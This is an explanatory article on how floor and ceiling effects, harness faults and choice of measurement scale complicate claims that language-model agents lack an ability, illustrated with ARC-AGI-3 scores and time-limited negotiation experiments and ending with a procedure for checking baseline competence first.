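# Floor and ceiling effects when diagnosing what language-model agents cannot do

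## What has to be shown before a model is said to lack an ability

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly all test takers score at the bottom, which hides real differences between them. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale, when the test is too easy. Psychologists found both long ago in intelligence tests and questionnaires. They also matter when researchers test what an artificial intelligence system cannot do, because a score near zero is often much weaker evidence of a missing ability than it looks. A system can fail a test of some ability for reasons unrelated to that ability, and researchers cannot tell from scores at the floor which reason applied.

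### Agents, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. The model reads the situation and picks an action, such as running code or making an offer to another agent. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks again, until it finishes the task or runs out of time. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI evaluation institutes, adds to this definition that an agent determines for itself how to accomplish the task, so it is not given a fixed sequence of steps.

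A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. An agent's score is often the share of attempted tasks it solves. The same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times.

The software between the model and the tasks is called the harness, though people in the field define the word slightly differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which feeds the model its inputs and manages its use of tools, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* also distinguishes the harness that makes an agent run from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tools that the model works from. This section uses "harness" for all the software that runs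 an agent, meaning its prompts, tools, time and step limits, and scoring, because a fault in any of these layers can lower the score in the same way. Anthropic's guide points out that anyone evaluating an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a psychologist gives an intelligence test written for adults to a class of four-year-olds. Nearly every child scores at or near the minimum. The children differ a good deal in vocabulary and memory, but the adult test has no questions easy enough to reveal those differences, as a test written for their age would. This is called a floor effect, which occurs when scores are so close to the minimum that they can't show real differences. If the psychologist then gives the children's test to their parents, most of the parents get everything right. This is a ceiling effect, where the same problem occurs near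 the maximum score. Even if every child failed a memory section on the adult test, that would not show that four-year-olds have no memory.

People more readily conclude that a model lacks an ability when the model is acting as an agent. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no rules or stated goal and has to work out the game by playing it. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a person needs when first playing the game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every frontier model (the most capable models at the time) scored below 1%, so any two of them differed by less than a percentage point. By July the best verified score was still only 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

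A model can score poorly on unfamiliar games because of its harness rather than an inability to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a change to the harness that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from step to step and condense a long history when it grew too large. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what it has seen, and plan with it. With this harness and no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though they reran the games that scored below 80 and kept the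 better result.

It seems fair to object that a harness of this kind gives the model a method of inquiry, when the games are partly meant to test whether the model can find one. The objection is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which mostly let the model keep its own notes. A good part of what kept the score near the floor was in the harness.

The same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, later showed a ceiling effect. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own interface. A better model could beat the second score by at most 0.1 percentage points. According to NAAIMES, benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models. ARC-AGI-3 was too hard at first and, within the year, became too easy in one of its setups.

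A score can only rise from a floor and only fall from a ceiling. If an agent already scores zero, removing a helpful cue cannot lower its score, whether or not the agent relied on the cue. If an agent already succeeds every time, adding a cue cannot raise its score, even if the cue would have helped on a harder task. Scores start to understate such effects some way before either extreme, by amounts that one can calculate. Anthropic notes that an evaluation at 100% can still detect a decline but not an improvement.

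### Two explanations for one failure

To argue that an agent lacks an ability, a researcher normally compares two versions of a task. The researcher first has to name the target ability, the one ability the evaluation is meant to test. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) addresses the philosophical question of what it means for a model to be able to do something. The comparison needs only a working description of the ability, but the description must be narrow, such as "acting on how much time is left" rather than "intelligence".

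The test condition is the version of the task in which success depends on the target ability. For example, an agent has to agree a contract with another agent within five minutes, and is told the time limit only once, at the start. The favourable condition removes the need for the target ability and keeps the rest of the task as similar as possible. In this example, the contract, partner and rewards could stay the same, with a deadline so distant that the agent can ignore it. What counts as favourable depends on how the researcher defines the ability. A harness that reports the remaining seconds at every turn is enough if the ability is only keeping count of elapsed time, but not if it is acting on the time left, because the agent still has to do something with the number.

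A model's baseline competence is how well it does the task when the target ability is not needed or is supplied from outside. The favourable condition is meant to measure this.

The inference then runs as follows.

1. The agent fails in the test condition.
2. At least two explanations fit. The agent may have a deficit, a shortfall in the target ability itself. Or it may lack baseline competence, in which case it would have failed with all the time in the world.
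3. The researcher runs the agent in the favourable condition.
4. If the agent succeeds there, a lack of baseline competence no longer explains the failure, and a deficit remains as a serious candidate. If the agent fails there too, both explanations stand exactly where they stood before.

Nothing else in the experiment can replace the last two steps. More runs of the test condition will make the estimate of the failure rate more precise but won't show what causes the failures. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) state that, for agents negotiating under time limits, a researcher can diagnose a deficit only where the agents are competent enough at baseline to close deals under favourable conditions.

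Success in the favourable condition is necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient, because two versions of a task rarely differ in only one respect. A countdown, for instance, shows the agent how much time is left and also reminds it that there is a deadline, so an agent that improves may have needed only the reminder.

### Why competent-looking systems fail the rest of the task

The second explanation matters in practice because agents often fail for reasons other than lacking the target ability. Developmental psychologists have debated for decades whether young children who fail a test lack the ability it targets or just can't cope with the test itself. Anything a task requires besides the target ability, such as following an output format, is called an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea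 to language models. They compared more and less demanding ways of testing analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, and the more demanding methods gave lower scores in all four. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less training data.

That last finding is a concern for anyone who ranks models. A test with heavy auxiliary demands pushes weaker models towards the floor first, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model handles those demands.

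Some auxiliary demands are hard to notice because people meet them without effort. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses puzzles in which the solver continues a pattern of letters. Some versions also require counting along a row of letters, which is easy for people but may cause a model to fail the whole puzzle. A low score therefore need not reflect any weakness at analogy.

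The harness can also lower a score. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults: a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous instructions, and tasks with a random element that no agent could have reproduced exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The guide's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable agent. A favourable condition can help reveal such faults because it uses the same grader and instructions. If those are faulty, the agent will probably fail there too, which warns the researcher before they publish a claim that the agent lacks an ability.

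In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) measured how often each explanation holds for twelve frontier models that take images and video as well as text. They gave the models correct answers to the preliminary steps and left the target ability to them, the reverse of a favourable condition, which supplies the target ability. On higher-level reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.72 and 54% of the errors disappeared. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75% of the errors remained. The reasoning tasks had the lowest scores before the intervention, so the plain results would have suggested that reasoning was the models' greatest weakness. With the earlier steps supplied, the models scored higher on reasoning than on either spatial or temporal tasks.

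### A score near zero is not itself the problem

A score near zero in the test condition is expected if the model lacks the ability and the task depends on it, so readers who distrust every low score because of floor effects go too far. The problem arises when the score is near zero in the favourable condition too.

Take three imaginary agents, each of which attempts the task 100 times in each condition.

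| Agent | Successes, test condition | Successes, favourable condition | What follows about the target ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 97 | A deficit is a serious candidate |
| B | 2 | 3 | Nothing |
| C | 96 | 98 | No sign of a deficit, if the test condition really demands the ability |

Agents A and B have the same score in the test condition, so a study that reported only that condition would give them the same diagnosis. The results support a diagnosis only for A, which can do everything else the task requires and lost 95 successes when it had to rely on the target ability. B would score about 2 with or without the ability, because it rarely succeeds even in the favourable condition. A deficit appears as a drop from the favourable score, so that score has to be high enough to fall. A favourable score near the maximum is therefore useful here, although it would spoil an experiment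 meant to show that further help improves the agent.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that high scores do not prove a model has an ability if it could have reached them by a shallow shortcut. If Agent C's deadline was so loose that an agent with no sense of time would have met it, success did not require the target ability, and C's 96 successes show only that the task was easy.

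Researchers can check basic competence before they test anything else. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each of five models 70 plain questions about dates before relying on a harder test of whether the models notice that an appointment has passed. Four of the five models answered at least 69 questions correctly.

The sensible order is to check competence in the favourable condition first, then set the difficulty and scoring so that results can rise or fall, then analyse the difference between the conditions, and only then judge whether the agent lacks the ability. An early mistake is serious because no analysis can recover a difference that never showed up in the scores.

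## Why scores near zero or near the maximum hide a deficit

An agent that closes 2% of its deals when it doesn't have to track time can lose at most two percentage points when it does. What we can infer from such a small loss depends on how the target ability combines with everything else the task requires. Two simple models of that combination give almost the same scores for agents near the floor but very different scores for competent ones. A researcher with data only from the floor therefore can't tell which model is right, or how much the deficit would lower the score of an agent that could otherwise do the task.

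### Two ways a deficit can lower a score

Suppose an agent uses the target ability successfully with probability t and does the rest of the task correctly with probability c, its baseline competence. The favourable condition doesn't require the target ability, so the agent scores c. The test condition requires both the ability and the rest of the task, so the agent scores c times t if the two successes are independent.

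If an agent handles time correctly on half of its attempts, t = 0.5. With c = 0.9, it scores 90% in the favourable condition and 45% in the test condition, a drop of 45 points that is easy to notice. With c = 0.02, the scores are 2% and 1%. The deficit is just as bad, but over 100 runs of each condition it amounts to a difference of about one success. In this product model, the ratio of the two scores is always t, but the drop in points is c(1 − t), which shrinks as competence c falls.

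In the product model, no amount of negotiating skill makes up for a poor sense of time. This is often wrong, because a very good negotiator may settle in two turns and never need to keep track of time. In the second model, strengths can offset weaknesses. Each attempt has a margin, the sum of the agent's skill, the ease of the task and some luck, and the agent succeeds if the margin is above zero. A helpful cue adds a fixed amount to the margin, and a deficit subtracts a fixed amount.

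If luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the part of the margin not due to luck equals the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. As that part grows, p rises along an S-shaped curve. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance 2.2 and a 99% chance 4.6. Adding b to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^b whatever the agent's starting chance of success, so the odds ratio is constant in this model.

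A cue's effect in percentage points depends heavily on the agent's starting score. If the cue shifts the log-odds of success by a small amount b, a starting score of p changes by roughly b × p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, the same cue changes the score about 25 times as much for an agent at 50%.

The table compares two deficits. One halves the success rate, as in the product model with t = 0.5, and the other halves the odds of success.

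| Score in the favourable condition | Test score if the deficit halves the success rate | Test score if the deficit halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 45.0% | 81.8% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 98.0% |

When a deficit lowers an agent's score from 2% to 1%, a researcher can't tell whether it halves the probability of success, p, or the odds, p/(1 − p). The two are almost equal near zero because 1 − p is almost 1. At 90%, halving the probability would lower the score by 45 points, while halving the odds would lower it by about eight. Even at 10%, the predicted scores would be 5.0% and 5.3%, and it would take tens of thousands of runs to tell them apart.

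The product and log-odds models also differ near the ceiling. In the product model, a score near 100% in the favourable condition is ideal, because nearly the whole deficit then appears in the test condition. In the log-odds model, halving the odds of success for an agent at 99% lowers its score by only about one percentage point.

### One countdown, worth anything from 0 to 83 points

Sehgal and colleagues published enough data to test both models on real agents. They had agents negotiate a job contract, either telling them only the initial time limit or also showing them a countdown at every turn. In the main runs, each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute.

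The researchers then removed this speech delay and added much shorter deadlines for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. With 15 seconds to negotiate, the agents closed 0% of deals without the countdown and 3% with it. With 30 seconds they closed 1% and 84%, with 60 seconds 83% and 96%, and with 120 seconds 100% either way. The same countdown therefore raised the closing rate by 3, 83, 13 and 0 percentage points. Someone who tested only the 15-second deadline would have concluded that the model can hardly use information about time, while someone who tested only the 120-second deadline would have concluded that it doesn't need any.

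Neither simple model fits these results. In the product model, t is the score without the countdown divided by the score with it, which is 0.01 at 30 seconds and 0.86 at 60. But t represents the language model's sense of time, which should not change with the deadline. The log-odds model doesn't fit either, because its odds ratio should also stay constant but is about 520 at 30 seconds and about 5 at 60. The 30-second figure is very imprecise because it rests on a closure rate of 1%, but even a true rate of 5% would give an odds ratio of about 100. At 15 seconds the odds ratio is undefined, because a score of zero has odds of zero and computing the ratio would mean dividing by them.

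A third description fits better, which is that the countdown helped about as much as doubling the deadline. Agents closed 84% of deals in 30 seconds with the countdown and 83% in 60 seconds without it. The other pairs are also close, at 3% in 15 seconds with the countdown against 1% in 30 without it, and 96% in 60 seconds against 100% in 120. This is a rule of thumb fitted afterwards to a handful of numbers, and it may not hold for any other model. But it is roughly consistent across these deadlines, and nobody could have found it by testing only one.

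The main runs included the speech delay and had deadlines of 240, 300 and 360 seconds. The table shows the closure rates, and the gains and odds ratios calculated from them, for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that had the highest closure rates in the study.

| Deadline | GPT-5.1-chat-latest, without and with countdown | Gain in points | Odds ratio | GPT-4.1, without and with countdown | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
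|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 0%, 8% | 8 | undefined | 9%, 33% | 24 | 5.0 |
| 300 s | 1%, 33% | 32 | 49 | 46%, 86% | 40 | 7.2 |
| 360 s | 11%, 56% | 45 | 10.3 | 79%, 97% | 18 | 8.6 |
| All three | 4.0%, 32.3% | 28 | 11.5 | 44.7%, 72.0% | 27 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 gained 24, 40 and 18 points, so the countdown seems to have helped most at the middle deadline and least at the longest. In log-odds, the gains are about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.2. This slight rise with the deadline could easily be chance, since each score is based on 100 negotiations. The log-odds model fits these results well, and most of the apparent peak at 300 seconds comes from the S-shaped curve being steepest for mid-range scores. But this evidence doesn't justify adopting log-odds as the correct scale, because they did not fit the no-delay results from the same study.

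Low scores also concealed harm in the study's follow-up runs, where the researchers instructed agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. With the speech delay, GPT-5-mini closed 14.3% of deals with this instruction and 16.3% without it, a loss of only 2 points. Without the delay, the instruction reduced its scores at the three deadlines from 98%, 98% and 95% to 21%, 52% and 60%, an average loss of 53 points. Removing the delay also changes the task in other ways, so scale alone does not explain the difference between the two losses. Few people would call 16% a floor, but a score of 16% cannot fall by 53 points. In the no-delay runs, the countdown could add almost nothing because GPT-5-mini was already near the maximum without it.

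### Which model gains more from the countdown

In the bottom row of the table, GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-4.1 gain nearly the same number of points, about 28 and 27. Their odds ratios are about 11.5 and 3.2, so GPT-5.1-chat-latest benefits far more on that scale.

A third calculation, the percentage by which the countdown reduced failures, puts GPT-4.1 ahead. Failures fell from 288 to 203 out of 300 for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a cut of 30%, and from 166 to 84 for GPT-4.1, a cut of 49%. All three calculations use the same counts correctly, but one gives a tie and the other two give opposite rankings.

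Which model gains more also depends on the deadline. In points, GPT-4.1 gains more at 240 and 300 seconds, but GPT-5.1-chat-latest gains far more at 360, when GPT-4.1 is approaching the ceiling. GPT-4.1's pooled odds ratio of 3.2 is lower than its odds ratio at any of the three deadlines, because pooling mixes negotiations that were nearly hopeless with others that were nearly certain to succeed, and the averaged curve is flatter than any of the curves that went into it. So a model's pooled odds ratio depends partly on which deadlines the researchers chose.

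### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. "The countdown helps this model more than that one" and "this model has the larger deficit" are both claims about interactions. Psychologists have known for decades that many such claims depend on the measurement scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. Two drivers on a 100 km trip each speed up by 10 km/h, one from 40 to 50 km/h and the other from 60 to 70 km/h. The changes are equal when measured in speed, but the first driver saves 30 minutes and the second saves about 14.

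Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the problem in memory research. In his imaginary experiment, people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the chance of a correct answer falls further in the second condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because forgetting is a loss of information from memory and the experimenter measured only correct answers. Loftus drew four rising curves that could convert the quality of the stored information into a chance of answering correctly. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster in the second condition. With the third it was equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it was slower in the second.

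He concluded that if a researcher knows only that the curve always rises, the only interactions safe to interpret are crossovers, where the order of two conditions depends on the other factor. Knowing that the curve bends only one way allows further inferences. For example, if each extra unit of ability adds less to the score than the one before, then someone who starts higher and gains more points than another person must also have gained more ability. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because an S bends upwards in its lower half and downwards in its upper half, so this inference fails near the floor.

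Loftus added in a note that his argument assumes that no true probability is exactly 0 or 1. This assumption matters for agents. Between these extremes, changing the scale can alter the size of a difference, but the order of the scores remains informative. At a hard floor, agents with different amounts of an ability all score zero, so their scores can't be used to rank them.

Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. To see how often psychologists rely on removable interactions, they reviewed the 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors. Only four were clear crossovers. They also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, and just four recognized a removable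 interaction as removable.

More data won't remove a difference created by the choice of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on interactions between genes and environment, shows that if two effects simply add on one scale, any curved change of scale produces an interaction, and a large enough sample will detect it. An evaluator who runs a million negotiations may get a very precise estimate of a difference that exists only when scores are measured in percentage points.

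Log-odds are not necessarily the right scale for successes and failures, even if they seem the natural one. Wagenmakers and colleagues considered a similar proposal and rejected it, because a scale that makes the statistics convenient need not match the underlying process, and there may be several levels of process, each with its own scale. They advise trying several plausible scales to see whether the pattern persists. They do accept interactions as descriptions of observed scores. A company that wants to know how many more contracts a countdown will bring in should count contracts, and percentage points are the right unit for that. The choice of scale becomes a problem when someone uses those counts to infer what the model lacks.

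Their other suggestion is to bring the groups to the same starting level before applying the change. The table allows a rough version of this, because GPT-5.1-chat-latest at 360 seconds and GPT-4.1 at 240 seconds have similar closure rates without the countdown, 11% and 9%. With the countdown, they reach 56% and 33%. GPT-5.1-chat-latest now improves more in points, in odds and in the share of failures saved, so the choice of scale makes little difference. However, GPT-5.1-chat-latest also had two more minutes than GPT-4.1.

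### Which patterns survive

The follow-up runs, which Sehgal and colleagues pooled over the three deadlines, contain a real crossover. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 35.7% of deals when it had to track the time itself and 23.7% with the countdown. GPT-4.1 closed 55.7% when it tracked the time and 70.3% with the countdown. Because the two models' scores move in opposite directions, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove the crossover. All four scores are far from both 0% and 100%. Each is based on 300 negotiations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

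Which aid works better overall depends on how one averages the two models' scores. The countdown scores slightly higher on the arithmetic mean, 47.0% to 45.7%, but tracking scores higher on the geometric mean, 44.6% to 40.8%. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends Loftus's argument to cover this. A design with two factors of two levels each yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest is the overall difference between the aids. In the main experiment's comparison of GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-4.1, it was the interaction, the one-point difference in their gains.

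An interaction can also look safe from a change of scale when it isn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, closed no deals in the main runs with its reasoning mode off, with or without the countdown, while GPT-4.1 gained 27 points with the countdown. Taken literally, the countdown affected one model and not the other, and rescaling cannot create a difference between two equal scores. Wagenmakers and colleagues put results like this in a separate borderline category because these cases depend on two scores being truly equal. They warn that a condition that is too hard or too easy makes scores look equal because small differences become hard to detect, as with Claude's two zeros.

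By comparison, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba also run with its reasoning mode off, closed 31.3% of deals without the countdown and 31.7% with it. Its score could have risen or fallen substantially, so the small change is decent evidence that the countdown had little effect, though it doesn't explain why.

A design with at least three levels of each factor allows a further test. Suppose three models with strengths r, q and p each attempt three versions of a task with eases a, b and c, and each score depends only on the sum of strength and ease, through some rising curve. If r does at least as well on b as q does on c, then r + b ≥ q + c. If q does at least as well on a as p does on b, then q + a ≥ p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and b gives r + a ≥ p + c, so r must do at least as well on a as p does on c.

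Loftus gives a table that fails a test measurement theorists call double cancellation. Both starting comparisons hold (70% against 65%, and 45% against 35%), but the last one fails (50% against 55%). No change of scale can make those numbers additive, even though no two lines cross. The test could suit evaluators who already run several models at several levels of difficulty, provided the differences are larger than the noise.

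### When a generally weaker model looks specially impaired

Schizophrenia researchers faced a related problem. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every kind of task, so a low score on a memory test is weak evidence of a memory problem in particular. Researchers therefore looked for differential deficits, meaning tasks on which the gap between patients and other people was unusually wide. In *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman argued that most of the studies published each year could not support claims of a differential deficit. When one of two tests is more reliable, the less able group will show a larger deficit on it, whatever the tests measure.

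Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people taking the test; the rest comes from chance. If two groups differ by one standard deviation in true ability, the gap in their observed scores, in standard deviations of those scores, is the square root of the reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 shows a gap of 0.9, and a test with a reliability of 0.36 shows a gap of 0.6. The larger gap on the first test looks like a special weakness, but it comes only from measuring a general weakness more accurately.

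A test's difficulty can affect how large a deficit appears. Groups that are weaker overall fall furthest behind on the tests with the highest reliability and the widest spread of scores, and those tests tend to consist of items of middling difficulty. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman (1984) recalled coming to suspect that this pattern had caused contradictory findings in their field. They expected the same problem in studies of children, people with brain damage and other low-scoring groups.

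Ceiling effects can also distort comparisons between language models that differ in general strength. Suppose a strong agent scores 98% in the favourable condition and 80% under a tight deadline, while a weaker agent scores 95% and 60%. Both pass any reasonable check of baseline competence. The strong agent lost 18 points and the weaker one 35, so the weaker agent appears to have about twice the trouble with time. In log-odds, however, each lost about 2.5, and the weaker agent was behind by about 1.0 in both conditions. That same gap amounts to three points near the ceiling and 20 points under the deadline. High scores in the favourable condition make it possible to suspect a deficit in either agent, but they don't make the sizes of the two drops comparable.

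The Chapmans' remedy was to match the two tests before comparing the groups. The tests should have the same reliability, the same shape of score distribution, and the same average, spread and shape of item difficulty. Researchers should match them using only ordinary test takers, because including the patients might remove the deficit they were looking for. The equivalent for agents would be to match both versions of a task on a set of reference models before testing the model suspected of a deficit.

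Matching on everything is laborious, and in a 1978 paper the Chapmans proposed a more general approach, which uses true-score variance (the variance of the scores multiplied by their reliability) as an index of how well a test discriminates. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) reports simulations in which the index accounted for only about 10% of the variance it should have predicted, and its usefulness changed with the difficulty, reliability and length of the test.

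Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, list two ways matched tests can mislead besides discriminating power. First, one group may be more familiar with the material or the task. For instance, Sehgal and colleagues adapted their hiring exercise from a widely used teaching case, and some models may have been trained on more discussions of it than others. Second, the groups may differ in an ability broader or narrower than the one the researcher named. An agent that ignores a countdown may ignore every short notice attached to a message, in which case "no sense of time" is too narrow a diagnosis.

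Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, objected to matching itself. Making two tests equally hard and equally reliable requires altering them, which changes the mental processes they draw on. The matched tests may then be statistically comparable but hard to interpret theoretically. Knight and Silverstein also cited evidence that a change in reliability can shrink the gap between groups as well as widen it, which undercuts the assumption behind matching.

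Their objection applies fairly strongly to agents. If the favourable version of a task is too easy and the researcher adds contract terms until the scores match, the two versions differ in bargaining difficulty as well as in the need for the target ability. The Chapmans were right about the artefact, but their solution can damage this kind of comparison. It seems better to leave the content unchanged and vary one quantity, such as the deadline, over a wide range.

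*Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, recommends using the psychometric function, the curve that relates performance to some property of the stimulus. The curve's position gives the level at which a person starts to succeed. Separately, a shallow slope points to inconsistent performance. For a negotiating agent, the deadline can serve as the stimulus, and the countdown that had the same effect as doubling the deadline shifted the curve's position. DeFreitas (2015), in a doctoral thesis that expressed the Chapmans' claims mathematically, found that researchers can validly infer a specific deficit, but only with an explicit statistical model of how abilities produce scores.

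General weakness cannot be the whole explanation when the model that scores higher changes between conditions. If a single ability determined success at every deadline, the same model would be ahead at all of them. The crossover between time tracking and the countdown is not such a reversal, because GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5.1-chat-latest with both aids. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off does show a reversal against GPT-4.1. In the main runs without the countdown, Qwen3-8B closed 24% of deals at 240 seconds to GPT-4.1's 9%, but at 360 seconds it closed 31% to GPT-4.1's 79%.

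So the two models differ, on any scale, in at least two respects that matter to the task. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, probably did better against the short deadline because its messages were shorter, so the result doesn't show that it has a better sense of time. It wrote about 48 words per message, and GPT-4.1 wrote about 106. At 150 words a minute, a 240-second limit has room for about 600 words, which is twelve of Qwen3-8B's messages or fewer than six of GPT-4.1's.

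## Checking baseline competence first

In a competence check, researchers run the favourable condition before they diagnose any deficit, to confirm that the agent can manage the rest of the task. The check usually takes few attempts. If an agent can't close a deal without a deadline, a few dozen attempts will show this, and researchers can skip the several hundred more they would have run with deadlines.

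### The procedure

1. Name the target ability, narrowly enough to say what supplying it from outside would involve. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61% targeted something with several parts, which they recommend measuring separately. Sehgal and colleagues, for instance, define temporal awareness as keeping track of time, anticipating how the other side will behave as time passes, and adjusting one's own strategy. A countdown supplies only the first.

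2. List the auxiliary demands. A negotiating agent has to reply in a fixed machine-readable format, keep its payoffs secret, bargain over seven contract terms and fit its messages into the time available. No list will be complete, so it helps to note how heavy each demand is. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates 19,535 test items by the abilities they require. Every item requires language, but 97% require it only at the two lowest levels, where a capable model is unlikely to fail. Output formats deserve more suspicion. Bean and colleagues suggest testing them on their own and letting the model retry.

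3. Build a favourable condition that removes the need for the target ability and changes as little else as possible. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) has an example from emergency medicine, where models diagnose patients with chest pain. Two of them, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b, came close to the best models when they didn't have to choose which medical tests to order, and lost most of that advantage when they did. That points to choosing tests as their weakness, more than medical knowledge.

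4. Run it for every model. Sehgal and colleagues report turn-limited negotiations, their check on bargaining skill without a clock, only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which closed at least 98% of deals. This says nothing about whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have done the same.

5. Fix the pass mark and the number of runs before looking at any results. Sehgal and colleagues restricted their follow-up experiments to three models whose results they could interpret without large floor effects, which was sensible, but they chose the models after seeing the main results and give no numerical mark.

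*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) follows the fifth step strictly. The researchers tested whether small language models are good enough for routine jobs inside a harness. They fixed the prompts, test items and thresholds before testing three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A model passed a task only if the confidence bound on its score cleared the threshold. None of the models passed any of the four tasks.

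The models failed for different reasons, though. On a task about recognising danger, the smallest model ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one only 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The largest did so 97% of the time but set its threshold for calling a case dangerous in the wrong place, which a researcher could fix by moving the threshold. So a failed check means that the evaluation can't yet diagnose the model, and the next step is to find out why or to make the task easier.

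### How high the mark should be

The mark depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Suppose the deficit, if there is one, halves the agent's success rate. The second column below gives the approximate number of runs needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the deficit with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The third gives the share of failures in the test condition that would not have happened without the deficit.

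| Score in the favourable condition | Runs needed per condition | Share of test failures due to the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 1% |
| 10% | 430 | 5% |
| 35% | 100 | 21% |
| 50% | 60 | 33% |
| 90% | 16 | 82% |

With 100 runs per condition, a favourable score of 35% is high enough to detect the deficit. It is far too low to show that the agent fails because of the deficit, since about four in five of its failures would have occurred anyway. For the deficit to explain most of the failures in this example, the favourable score has to exceed two thirds. Even if the deficit were total, so that the agent never succeeded in the test condition, the favourable score would have to exceed one half.

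A baseline threshold of 80% or 90% therefore seems right for most published diagnoses, which are nearly always claims about why agents fail. A researcher who only wants to show that some deficit exists can accept a lower threshold and do more runs. A threshold of 99% would be hard to justify because it would exclude most weaker models, so the findings would apply only to the strongest.

Whatever the threshold, the observed score must exceed it by enough to allow for chance. To be reasonably sure that an agent's true success rate is above 80%, a researcher needs at least 88 successes in 100 runs, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval just above 80%. Fourteen successes in 14 runs are not quite enough, since an agent with a true rate of 79% could achieve that by chance.

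### One check per model, or one per item

An average score can hide a failure on a skill that the main task needs. Su and colleagues gave five models a 70-question date test, with 14 questions of each of five kinds. The weakest model, qwen3-vl-plus, answered 57 correctly, or 81%, which would just pass a threshold of 80%. It answered every question of four kinds correctly, but only one of the 14 that asked it to recognise a past date, and the study was about whether models notice that a date has passed. Each skill that the main task needs should therefore at least have its own threshold.

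Some researchers check baseline competence on every item. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that excludes a multiple-choice question from a model's later tests whenever the model gets the original version wrong. If the model already fails the original, rewording the question can't make its performance on that item any worse. The rule also helps when the average score is mediocre. An agent that scores 50% may always get half the items right and always get the rest wrong, in which case the first half can still be used for testing.

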